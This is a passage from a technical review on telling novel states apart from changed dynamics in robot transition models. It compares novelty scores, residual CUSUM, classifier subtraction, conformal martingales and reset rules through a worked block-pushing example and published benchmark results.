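Mittag and colleagues combined ACTI with a Mahalanobis score on state-action pairs, which they call an *occupancy* score. Compared with ACTI alone, the combination had an AUROC 0.001 lower, which is within the margin of error, and raised alarms 4.7 steps later. The occupancy score by itself ranked tenth of the 15 detectors.

The study does not show that novelty detection is redundant, because none of the faults it tests creates novel states with predictable transitions, the situation the occupancy score is meant for. The regime switch comes closest, because it moves the recorded states away from their usual values. But it also enlarges their fluctuations, so the recorded state changes by more than the actions can explain, and a transition model can detect that. ACTI's AUROC was also already close to 1, which left little room for improvement.

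For the block, the missing test would raise the target speed to 2 m/s, keep the floor dry, and run the detectors. The Mahalanobis distance and the disagreement of the straight-line models rise sharply, as in case A, while the residual has an AUROC of about 0.52, barely above chance. The score that looked redundant in the benchmark would be almost the only one to respond. The high-speed pendulum tests of Prashant and colleagues have this structure, but neither of the two benchmark studies by Mittag and colleagues includes such a test.

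Such a test would also have to record whether the model is wrong in the novel states, because an alarm there is useful only if it is. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does part of this by comparing the uncertainty penalties of offline methods with the learned model's true error during imagined runs, where the physics is the same as in the data. The penalties followed the model's error more closely than the distance from the data, and successful penalties could assign very low uncertainty to points far outside the data. For the straight-line model, disagreement and distance rank all inputs identically, so this difference must come from the networks' ability to extrapolate well in some directions. That ability makes disagreement a better guide to error than distance is, but a worse detector of novelty. In Vakalis's results on world models, the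 link between disagreement and error vanished under random actions, which is a reason not to rely on either.

Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, keeps the two signals apart when checking a plan before a robot executes it. The plan may contradict the transition model or merely differ from recorded behaviour, and a single combined score hides which. Or tested the checks on a simulated pushing task called PushT, using 700 normal windows of 32 transitions and 5,250 artificially altered ones. The error against the transition model had an AUROC of 0.982, while the maximum of several different signals had an AUROC of 0.957, so combining the signals also reduced accuracy. The check can't reveal changed dynamics because it comes before the action. The monitors also had no measurement of the object's motion, since they received only the pusher's position and the goal.

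### Tests on real robots

Mittag and colleagues note that their study is limited by its use of simulation and by faults that always begin abruptly at a preset step. Experiments on real robots with changed payloads and actuators mainly measure how well the robot performs after the change.

*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) reports one of the more systematic hardware tests, with three fault severities and ten trials per condition. The researchers either weakened the commands to a robot arm or made the arm ignore small commands. A learned correction to the controller shortened recovery by up to 19.5%, but by less under the most severe faults. Either faster detection or a better correction could explain this improvement.

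The same problem applies to *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025), which tested a real quadrotor with swinging payloads and payloads dropped in flight. Its model uses the likelihood of incoming data to infer whether the dynamics have shifted, and gives old data less weight when it infers a shift. The paper reports better predictions, faster recovery and closer tracking of the flight path than comparable methods.

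*CARO* (2026) runs a cleaner payload test on a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers had 100 copies of the robot walk at 0.8 m/s and doubled the mass of each torso from 5.6 to 11.2 kg after three seconds. The robot's residual estimates changed in patterns consistent with a new load distribution. On the real robot, the policy walked steadily with 8.5 kg on its back, while a baseline fell with 6.5 kg. The real-robot trials measured walking and did not count false alarms.

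The hardware study closest to the methods in the benchmarks is Yadav, Ujjawal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime-Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation*. Their drone carries a robot arm and flies with changing payloads. For each output of the transition model, a monitor keeps a running average of the squared standardised residual $z_t$,

$$g_t = \alpha \min(z_t^2,\, c^2) + (1-\alpha)\, g_{t-1},$$

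where $\alpha$ sets how fast old values fade and $c$ limits the influence of a single wild reading. For the block, $z_t^2$ averages 1 on the dry floor and 7 on the wet one. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no limit on single readings, $g_t$ would typically pass 3 about four steps after the spill.

The drone's monitor raises an alarm only when several outputs exceed their thresholds at the same time, because a faulty sensor tends to disturb one output while a new payload disturbs many. The monitor takes its residuals from a second copy of the model that keeps learning at its ordinary pace after an alarm. Otherwise, each alarm would change the uncertainty used to judge the next residual. The researchers set the thresholds from normal flights and don't claim a formal guarantee on false alarms.

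No published study seems to have compared density scores, disagreement and prediction error on a real robot whose friction or payload changes at a known moment. Such a study would need to run the robot for far longer without the change than with it, because ten short trials can't show whether a detector raises at most one false alarm per day.

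## How can a system tell which kind it faces, and what should it do?

A system can usually tell the two kinds of mismatch apart by tracking a novelty score and a prediction residual separately. The novelty score measures whether the model has data for the current state and action, and the residual measures whether the model's prediction was right.

### Reading the two signals together

For the block, the novelty score can be the Mahalanobis distance of speed and force, with a 95% threshold of 2.45. A single residual is too noisy to act on, so the second signal should be a running sum of log-likelihood ratios (CUSUM), which detects the wet floor in about three steps.

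| Novelty score | Running sum of residuals | Example | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.5 m/s, dry floor | The model fits | Trust it for pushes like the recent ones |
| High | Low | 2 m/s, dry floor | The model is extrapolating, correctly so far | Slow down, or collect data at this speed |
| Low | High | 0.5 m/s, wet floor | The dynamics have changed | Stop relying on the model and refit it on new data |
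| High | High | 2 m/s, and the block speeds up unexpectedly | Undecided | Return to a familiar speed and measure again |

Suppose the model is a flexible neural network, and at 2 m/s the block gains 0.049 m/s more per step than the network predicts. To find out whether the floor is wet or the network has extrapolated badly, the controller can cut the force to zero and let the block slow to 0.5 m/s, which takes about 10 steps on a dry floor and 15 on a wet one. It then restarts the running sum and pushes with 6 N. The sum crosses its threshold again in about three steps if the floor is wet, but stays near zero if the floor is dry and the network extrapolated badly.

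A change that acts only at high speed, such as a loose cover that catches the air, would also be undetectable at 0.5 m/s. The log isn't enough to distinguish such a change from bad extrapolation, but both require new data at high speed.

Changed dynamics can also end up in the undecided row. Under a steady 6 N push, a system that first checks the two signals 15 steps after the spill would find both high, because the block has already reached unfamiliar speeds. The system can fix this by adding up residuals only on steps whose novelty score is below its threshold. Even after the proportional controller with 10 N per m/s has settled on the wet floor, two thirds of its steps count, so the alarm goes off after four or five steps instead of three.

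Prashant and colleagues draw a similar two-by-two table, but its axes are the agent's uncertainty about its future reward and the probability of the observed transition. They count every improbable transition as out-of-distribution, whatever the agent's uncertainty. When the agent is confident but the transition is improbable, they say that either the environment has changed or the state's outcome is always random. A transition model that learns its own noise level can partly distinguish these cases, because it predicts a wide range of outcomes at the random states. When the agent is uncertain but the transition is probable, they treat the step as normal and attribute the uncertainty to states that may come later.

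### Two classifiers and a subtraction

The running sum requires a transition model. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train two classifiers to distinguish new data from old. The first takes the whole transition $(s,a,s')$ and outputs the probability $C_3$ that it came from the new data. The second takes only $(s,a)$ and outputs the corresponding probability $C_2$.

Suppose the classifiers are perfect and the old and new data sets have the same size. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of each classifier equal a log ratio of probabilities:

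$$\log\frac{C_3}{1-C_3} = \log\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(s,a,s')}{p_{\text{train}}(s,a,s')}, \qquad \log\frac{C_2}{1-C_2} = \log\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{train}}(s,a)}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the transition law:

$$\log\frac{C_3}{1-C_3} - \log\frac{C_2}{1-C_2} = \log\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(s'\mid s,a)}{p_{\text{train}}(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

If the data sets differ in size, both classifiers' log odds shift by the same constant, which the subtraction removes. Averaged over deployment transitions, the second classifier's log odds and the difference are the two terms of the chain rule. In case B, the second classifier can't do better than $C_2 = 0.5$, so its log odds are zero, while the first classifier's log odds average 3.0. In case A, both classifiers' log odds average 28.1 and the difference is zero.

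Eysenbach and colleagues add this difference to the reward in the source environment. When they left out the second classifier, performance dropped considerably, because the first classifier's output also depends on how often the agent visits a state in each domain.

A test for changed dynamics should also take the action into account. In one experiment, the effects of "up" and "down" in a single state were swapped between two versions of a small grid world. Because a random policy collected the data, the next states were equally frequent in both versions, and an older method whose classifier ignored the action never solved the task. The two-classifier method solved it in 80% of trials.

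The approach has three weaknesses for a running agent. It needs a batch of new data before it can give a result. With only a few new transitions, the classifiers tend to overfit, which Eysenbach and colleagues countered by adding noise to the inputs. The subtraction also becomes unreliable when novelty is high. In case A, the difference would be between two large and badly estimated numbers, because log odds of 28.1 mean odds of more than a trillion to one, which no classifier can estimate from 500 examples. The method is therefore least dependable in the undecided row of the table.

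The classifiers tolerate dependent data from a controller if the batch is long enough to represent what the controller does, but they provide no bound on false alarms. They have had mixed success as a way of training policies. Lyu and colleagues included this method in their benchmark and found that no method performed best on every kind of dynamics shift.

### Betting that nothing has changed

*Conformal* tests bound false alarms without a formula for the noise. A *conformal p-value* is based on how a new observation's score ranks among earlier ones. For the block, the score is the residual. If 4 of the 500 logged residuals are larger than the new one, the p-value is about 0.01. If the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering is equally probable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

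A *conformal martingale* turns the p-values into a running measure of evidence for a change. The measure is the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each step that the p-value will be small. One possible bet multiplies the capital by $1.5 - p$. If nothing has changed, this factor averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit, and the probability that the capital ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$.

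On the wet floor, a typical p-value of 0.01 multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.49, so reaching 10,000 takes about 25 steps. CUSUM needs three, but it requires both noise distributions in advance and guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 10,000 steps apart on average. The gambler has at most one chance in 10,000 of ever raising a false alarm. However, this bet loses about 4% of the capital per step on a dry floor, so the gambler would take far longer to respond after a long quiet period. Practical versions spread the capital over several bets, or start a new gambler at every step and add up their winnings. Adding up winnings weakens the guarantee to a minimum average time between false alarms.

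Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, built a version of the test for changes in the conditional distribution. Vovk considers labels that cause the observations, as a disease causes symptoms. Concept shift then means that the symptoms of a disease change, and *label shift* means that some diseases become more common. The test ranks each observation only among earlier ones with the same label, so changes in label frequency don't affect it. For a robot, the state-action pair corresponds to the disease and the next state to the symptoms. The method needs a finite number of labels, so speeds and forces would have to be binned.

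Vovk also shows that multiplying the capital from a test for concept shift by the capital from a test for label shift gives a valid test of exchangeability. The logarithms of the two amounts add, much like the terms of the chain rule. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits, the capital from the concept-shift test reached about $10^{10}$, beginning to climb only over the last 2,007 images. The capital from the label-shift test exceeded $10^{18}$. Strictly, the product is valid only if the two tests break ties with independent random numbers, a condition Vovk ignored in the experiment.

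Vovk's test lets the labels follow any pattern, which would be useful for a controller, but its exchangeability condition fails in that setting. In a handwritten letter, "q" is nearly always followed by "u", but the shapes of the q's can still be exchangeable because the shape of a "q" doesn't affect which letter comes next. The block's next speed, however, becomes part of its next state-action pair, so swapping two outcomes would contradict the pairs that follow.

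Residuals avoid most of this problem. If the model is accurate and the noise is independent with the same distribution everywhere, the residuals are exchangeable whatever the controller does. They stop being exchangeable if the noise depends on the state, as it does near contacts, or if the model extrapolates badly. A residual test can therefore respond to novel states as well as to changed dynamics, so it needs a novelty test alongside it.

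*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) describes two such tests. The test for covariate shift scores an input by its distance to its nearest neighbour, and the test for concept shift uses the distance to the nearest neighbour with the same label. In a simulated robot task, the capital rose sharply soon after the table changed colour between demonstrations. The paper mainly aims to train an encoder that hides such changes from the detector, which makes the robot's policy less sensitive to colour. A novelty monitor that used this encoder's output would also miss the new colour, which is acceptable only if colour has no effect on the task.

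### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two conformal martingales in parallel. One monitors only the inputs, using nearest-neighbour distances, and the main one monitors the model's errors. When the input monitor crosses a threshold, the main monitor starts weighting each old error by the estimated ratio of its input's new probability to its old one. Suppose the model's errors were always larger when the block moved fast, and the block now spends most of its time at 0.8 m/s. The weights make the monitor compare new errors mainly with old ones from around that speed, so the usual large errors don't cause an alarm.

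If only the input monitor rises, the covariate shift is mild and the system adapts to it. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the cause is concept shift. If both rise, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

That last diagnosis can be wrong in a closed loop. Under a steady 6 N push on the wet floor, the main monitor would need about 25 steps of evidence, and by then the block would be moving at about 1.8 m/s. The input monitor would also rise, so the system would attribute the error to the unfamiliar speed when the wet floor had caused it. The decision table more safely leaves this case undecided until the block returns to a familiar speed.

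Prinster and colleagues tested how quickly their main monitor detects concept shift in tabular data on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. Its average delay was between 116 and 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the error rate directly and has a comparable limit on false alarms. At the block's 20 steps per second, the shorter delays would last 6 to 10 seconds. The advantage was much smaller when both methods had to control only the average time between false alarms, and it disappeared on the bicycle data.

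Prinster and colleagues later found a three-observation counterexample to the guarantee as stated in early versions of their paper, and added a condition called *bag sufficiency*. Under this condition, each new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. A controller's data violate this because the block's next speed depends on its latest speed, so order matters. The practical version of the monitor makes the stronger assumption that observations are independent both before and after a shift.

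Under the proportional controller with 10 N per m/s, 75% of each speed error carries over to the next step, so the block has runs of above-average speeds that an input monitor can mistake for a shift. Using only every tenth step cuts the correlation between successive samples to about 6% but makes detection roughly ten times slower. The main monitor avoids most of this dependence by using residuals, but the input monitor can't, because it has to use the speeds themselves.

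### What a guaranteed detection rate requires

Prashant and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, on the share of anomalies their detector finds. They train five conditional variational autoencoders that each learn to compress and reconstruct the next state given the current one. The policy is fixed, so the current state also determines the action. They argue that the reconstruction error, unlike the error of a probabilistic transition model, also rises for transitions that are rare in training, so the detector responds to unfamiliar states as well as to changed dynamics.

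To set the threshold, they run the agent in the training environment, sort the rebuilding errors, and pick the error at a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The alarm goes off if the errors of all five networks exceed this threshold. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors, so a single network's error exceeds it on 95% of normal transitions. The error also exceeds it on at least 95% of anomalous transitions if anomalies have errors at least as large as normal transitions do. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use five networks that must all agree to reduce false alarms. Requiring agreement also lowers the detection rate that the calibration can guarantee.

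The more common conformal method sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on normal data, which limits false alarms to 5% but doesn't guarantee detection. Normal data alone can't support a useful detection guarantee because they don't show how large the anomalous errors will be. Adding a 0.02 kg payload to a block, for example, would barely change the errors.

The calibration also assumes exchangeable errors, but Prashant and colleagues use consecutive steps of a running agent and count five related errors per step. The stated confidence is therefore at best approximate for a single run, though longer calibration runs or separate episodes would help.

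In simulation, their detector had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 for changed dynamics across four tasks, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. For unfamiliar states, their detector scored 0.77 to 0.94. An older detector based on uncertainty about future reward came close on most tasks and did better on the pendulum, with 0.82 against 0.80. They didn't report results for PEDM and DEXTER on unfamiliar states because neither was designed to detect them, so their experiments don't test the claim that such detectors miss unfamiliar states. A single alarm for both kinds of mismatch also doesn't show which kind is present, which the decision table requires.

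### Keep the old data or discard them

A system should treat its logged data in opposite ways for novel states and changed dynamics. When the block moves at a new, higher speed on a dry floor, the old pushes are still correct, so the system should keep them and add new ones. Adding twenty pushes around 2 m/s, which is one second of data, reduces the straight-line model's typical error at that speed from 0.0068 to 0.0037 m/s, and adding a hundred reduces it to 0.0019 m/s. If the new speeds are dangerous, the controller can slow the block to familiar speeds, where the model is still reliable.

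On a wet floor, retreating to familiar speeds gives no protection, since the model is wrong at those speeds too. The system has to suspend any safety guarantee that rests on the old model, even for states it has visited thousands of times. It needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the old friction coefficient. For instance, if the designer knows that the coefficient never falls below 0.10, any push under 1.96 N will slow the 2 kg block. The system also has to discard the old log, because pooling new pushes with old ones leaves the model wrong, as the earlier example of naive retraining showed.

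Mistaking either kind of mismatch for the other is harmful. Suppose a system mistakes the fast block for a change in dynamics, discards its log and keeps only 20 pushes around 2 m/s. Its typical error at 0.5 m/s then rises from 0.0009 to about 0.034 m/s, nearly 40 times as much, even though the floor has not changed.

Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, automate the decision to discard data. *Bayesian optimisation* looks for the best setting of a system by trying one setting at a time and using a Gaussian process to predict the results of the others. Their method treats the system as fixed until an observation $y$ at setting $x$ satisfies

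$$|y - \mu(x)| > \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\pi^2 t^2}{3\delta}}\;\big(\sigma(x) + \sigma_n\big),$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the Gaussian process's prediction and uncertainty, $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $t$ counts the observations since the last reset. It then discards everything except the latest observation. If the system never changes, the probability of ever resetting is at most $\delta$, which Brunzema and colleagues set to 0.1 in all their experiments.

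The rule combines novelty and prediction error in one inequality. Where the Gaussian process has little data, $\sigma(x)$ is large, so the system discards its log only after a larger prediction error. The guarantee holds even though the optimiser chooses each setting from earlier results. It assumes that the unknown function fits the Gaussian process's prior and that the noise is independent and normally distributed.

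Brunzema and colleagues tuned four settings of a controller for a simulated cart-pole and multiplied the friction in the pole's bearing by 2.5 after 100 trials. Over 50 runs, the method outperformed every competitor, including one that reset at fixed intervals and one that gradually forgot old data. But that change was large and abrupt. For the block, the threshold after 500 pushes is about 0.118 m/s, or nearly six standard deviations of the noise, while the wet floor shifts the outcome by only 0.049 m/s. Each new push also moves the prediction towards the wet-floor outcome, which makes later pushes less surprising, so the rule has only about a 2% chance of ever resetting after the spill. Resetting when a running sum crosses its threshold would work much better for a change of this size.

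A full reset can also discard too much, and Brunzema and colleagues suggest partial resets as future work. If only friction has changed, the old data still show how force affects speed. The system can keep the coefficients that describe this effect and estimate only the constant term, which takes about 16 pushes to reach an average accuracy of 0.005 m/s. Refitting the whole line to the same accuracy takes about 48 pushes. But the system can do this only if it knows that friction changed and mass did not.

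### Small pushes that expose hidden changes

A system can often find out what changed by *probing*, or adding small variations to its actions to see how the outcome responds. Suppose the block starts to slow down under a 6 N push. As before, a friction coefficient of 0.36 and a mass of 2.5 kg would explain the slowdown equally well. Holding the speed at 0.5 m/s now takes about 7 N in either case, so the controller can alternate between 6 N and 8 N. If friction has changed, the average residual is the same for both pushes. If the block is heavier, the averages differ by 0.5. That difference reaches three standard errors after 144 pushes, or about 7 seconds.

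Alternating between 5 N and 9 N would take only 36 pushes, but 9 N is three standard deviations above the log's mean. The straight-line model is still accurate there, but a neural network might not be, and the residual could again come from either novelty or changed dynamics. Probes therefore work best when they are as strong as possible within the familiar range.

Probing is also the only way to check the first row of the table, which covers only the pushes that the block has recently made. Brunzema and colleagues note the same limit in their method, which can detect a change only at the setting it has just tried. Suppose a worn motor can't deliver more than 8 N. An occasional 8.4 N push is just inside the novelty threshold and shifts the residual by half a standard deviation. The running sum needs about 74 such pushes to raise an alarm, so at one push per second, it would detect the fault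 in a little over a minute.

### Separating faulty sensors from changed dynamics

A corrupted sensor can raise either signal even though the state is familiar and the dynamics haven't changed. The March 2026 paper *TRIAGE* separates sensor faults from changed dynamics and gives each its own response. Its test case is a simulated robot arm, controlled by a fixed policy, that lifts a cube.

The sensor signal is the Mahalanobis distance of the current observation from those in normal operation. The dynamics signal is the error of an ensemble's average prediction. To keep sensor noise from raising this error, the ensemble is trained on both clean and noisy observations, always with the clean outcome as the target. When the sensor signal is high, the system averages five new readings. When the dynamics signal is high, it reduces the policy's action by 30%.

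The table gives the percentage of 1,000 attempts in which the arm lifted the cube.

| Response | No fault | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always average the readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always weaken the action | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Either signal triggers both responses | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
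| Each signal triggers its own response | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

With a heavier cube, triggering both responses did slightly worse than doing nothing. The 2.3-point gap could be chance in one comparison, but the gap was 2.3 to 3.4 points for all four changes in mass or friction tested. The signals were also fairly specific. Noisy sensors set off the sensor alarm on 85.2% of steps and the dynamics alarm on 1.8%. The heavier cube set off the dynamics alarm on only 12.4% of steps, mainly while the arm was grasping or holding it, since the cube's mass has no effect before contact.

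The size of the improvement depends partly on averaged readings that a real robot can't obtain, because they are made by adding fresh noise to the simulator's true state. The researchers suggest using a filter or a learned denoiser instead, but they didn't test either.

The scheme also has no category for a novel state. With the block at 2 m/s on a dry floor, the Mahalanobis distance is 7.5, which *TRIAGE* would treat as a sensor fault. Averaging more readings would do no harm, but a denoiser trained on the log might "correct" the speed to something near 0.5 m/s. A system can guard against this by checking how the reading reached its current value. A real block accelerates through the speeds in between, with small residuals, while a faulty sensor whose reading jumps from 0.5 to 2 m/s in one step produces a residual of 75 standard deviations.

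When the researchers set the dynamics threshold from stored calibration transitions, the alarm went off on more than 98% of fault-free steps, because prediction errors were 5 to 10 times larger once the policy was running. They fixed this by running the policy normally for 300 steps and setting the threshold at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors from that run. A robot needs a similar calibration run in its own closed loop before its alarms can be useful.

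Weakening the action is only a stopgap, and whether it helps depends on what changed. Suppose the controller pushes with 5.88 N to hold the block's speed. On the wet floor, a 30% cut gives 4.12 N, close to the 3.92 N needed there. With 1 kg of cargo on a dry floor, holding the speed takes 8.82 N, so the block slows even without the cut, and the cut makes it stop in about six steps instead of ten.
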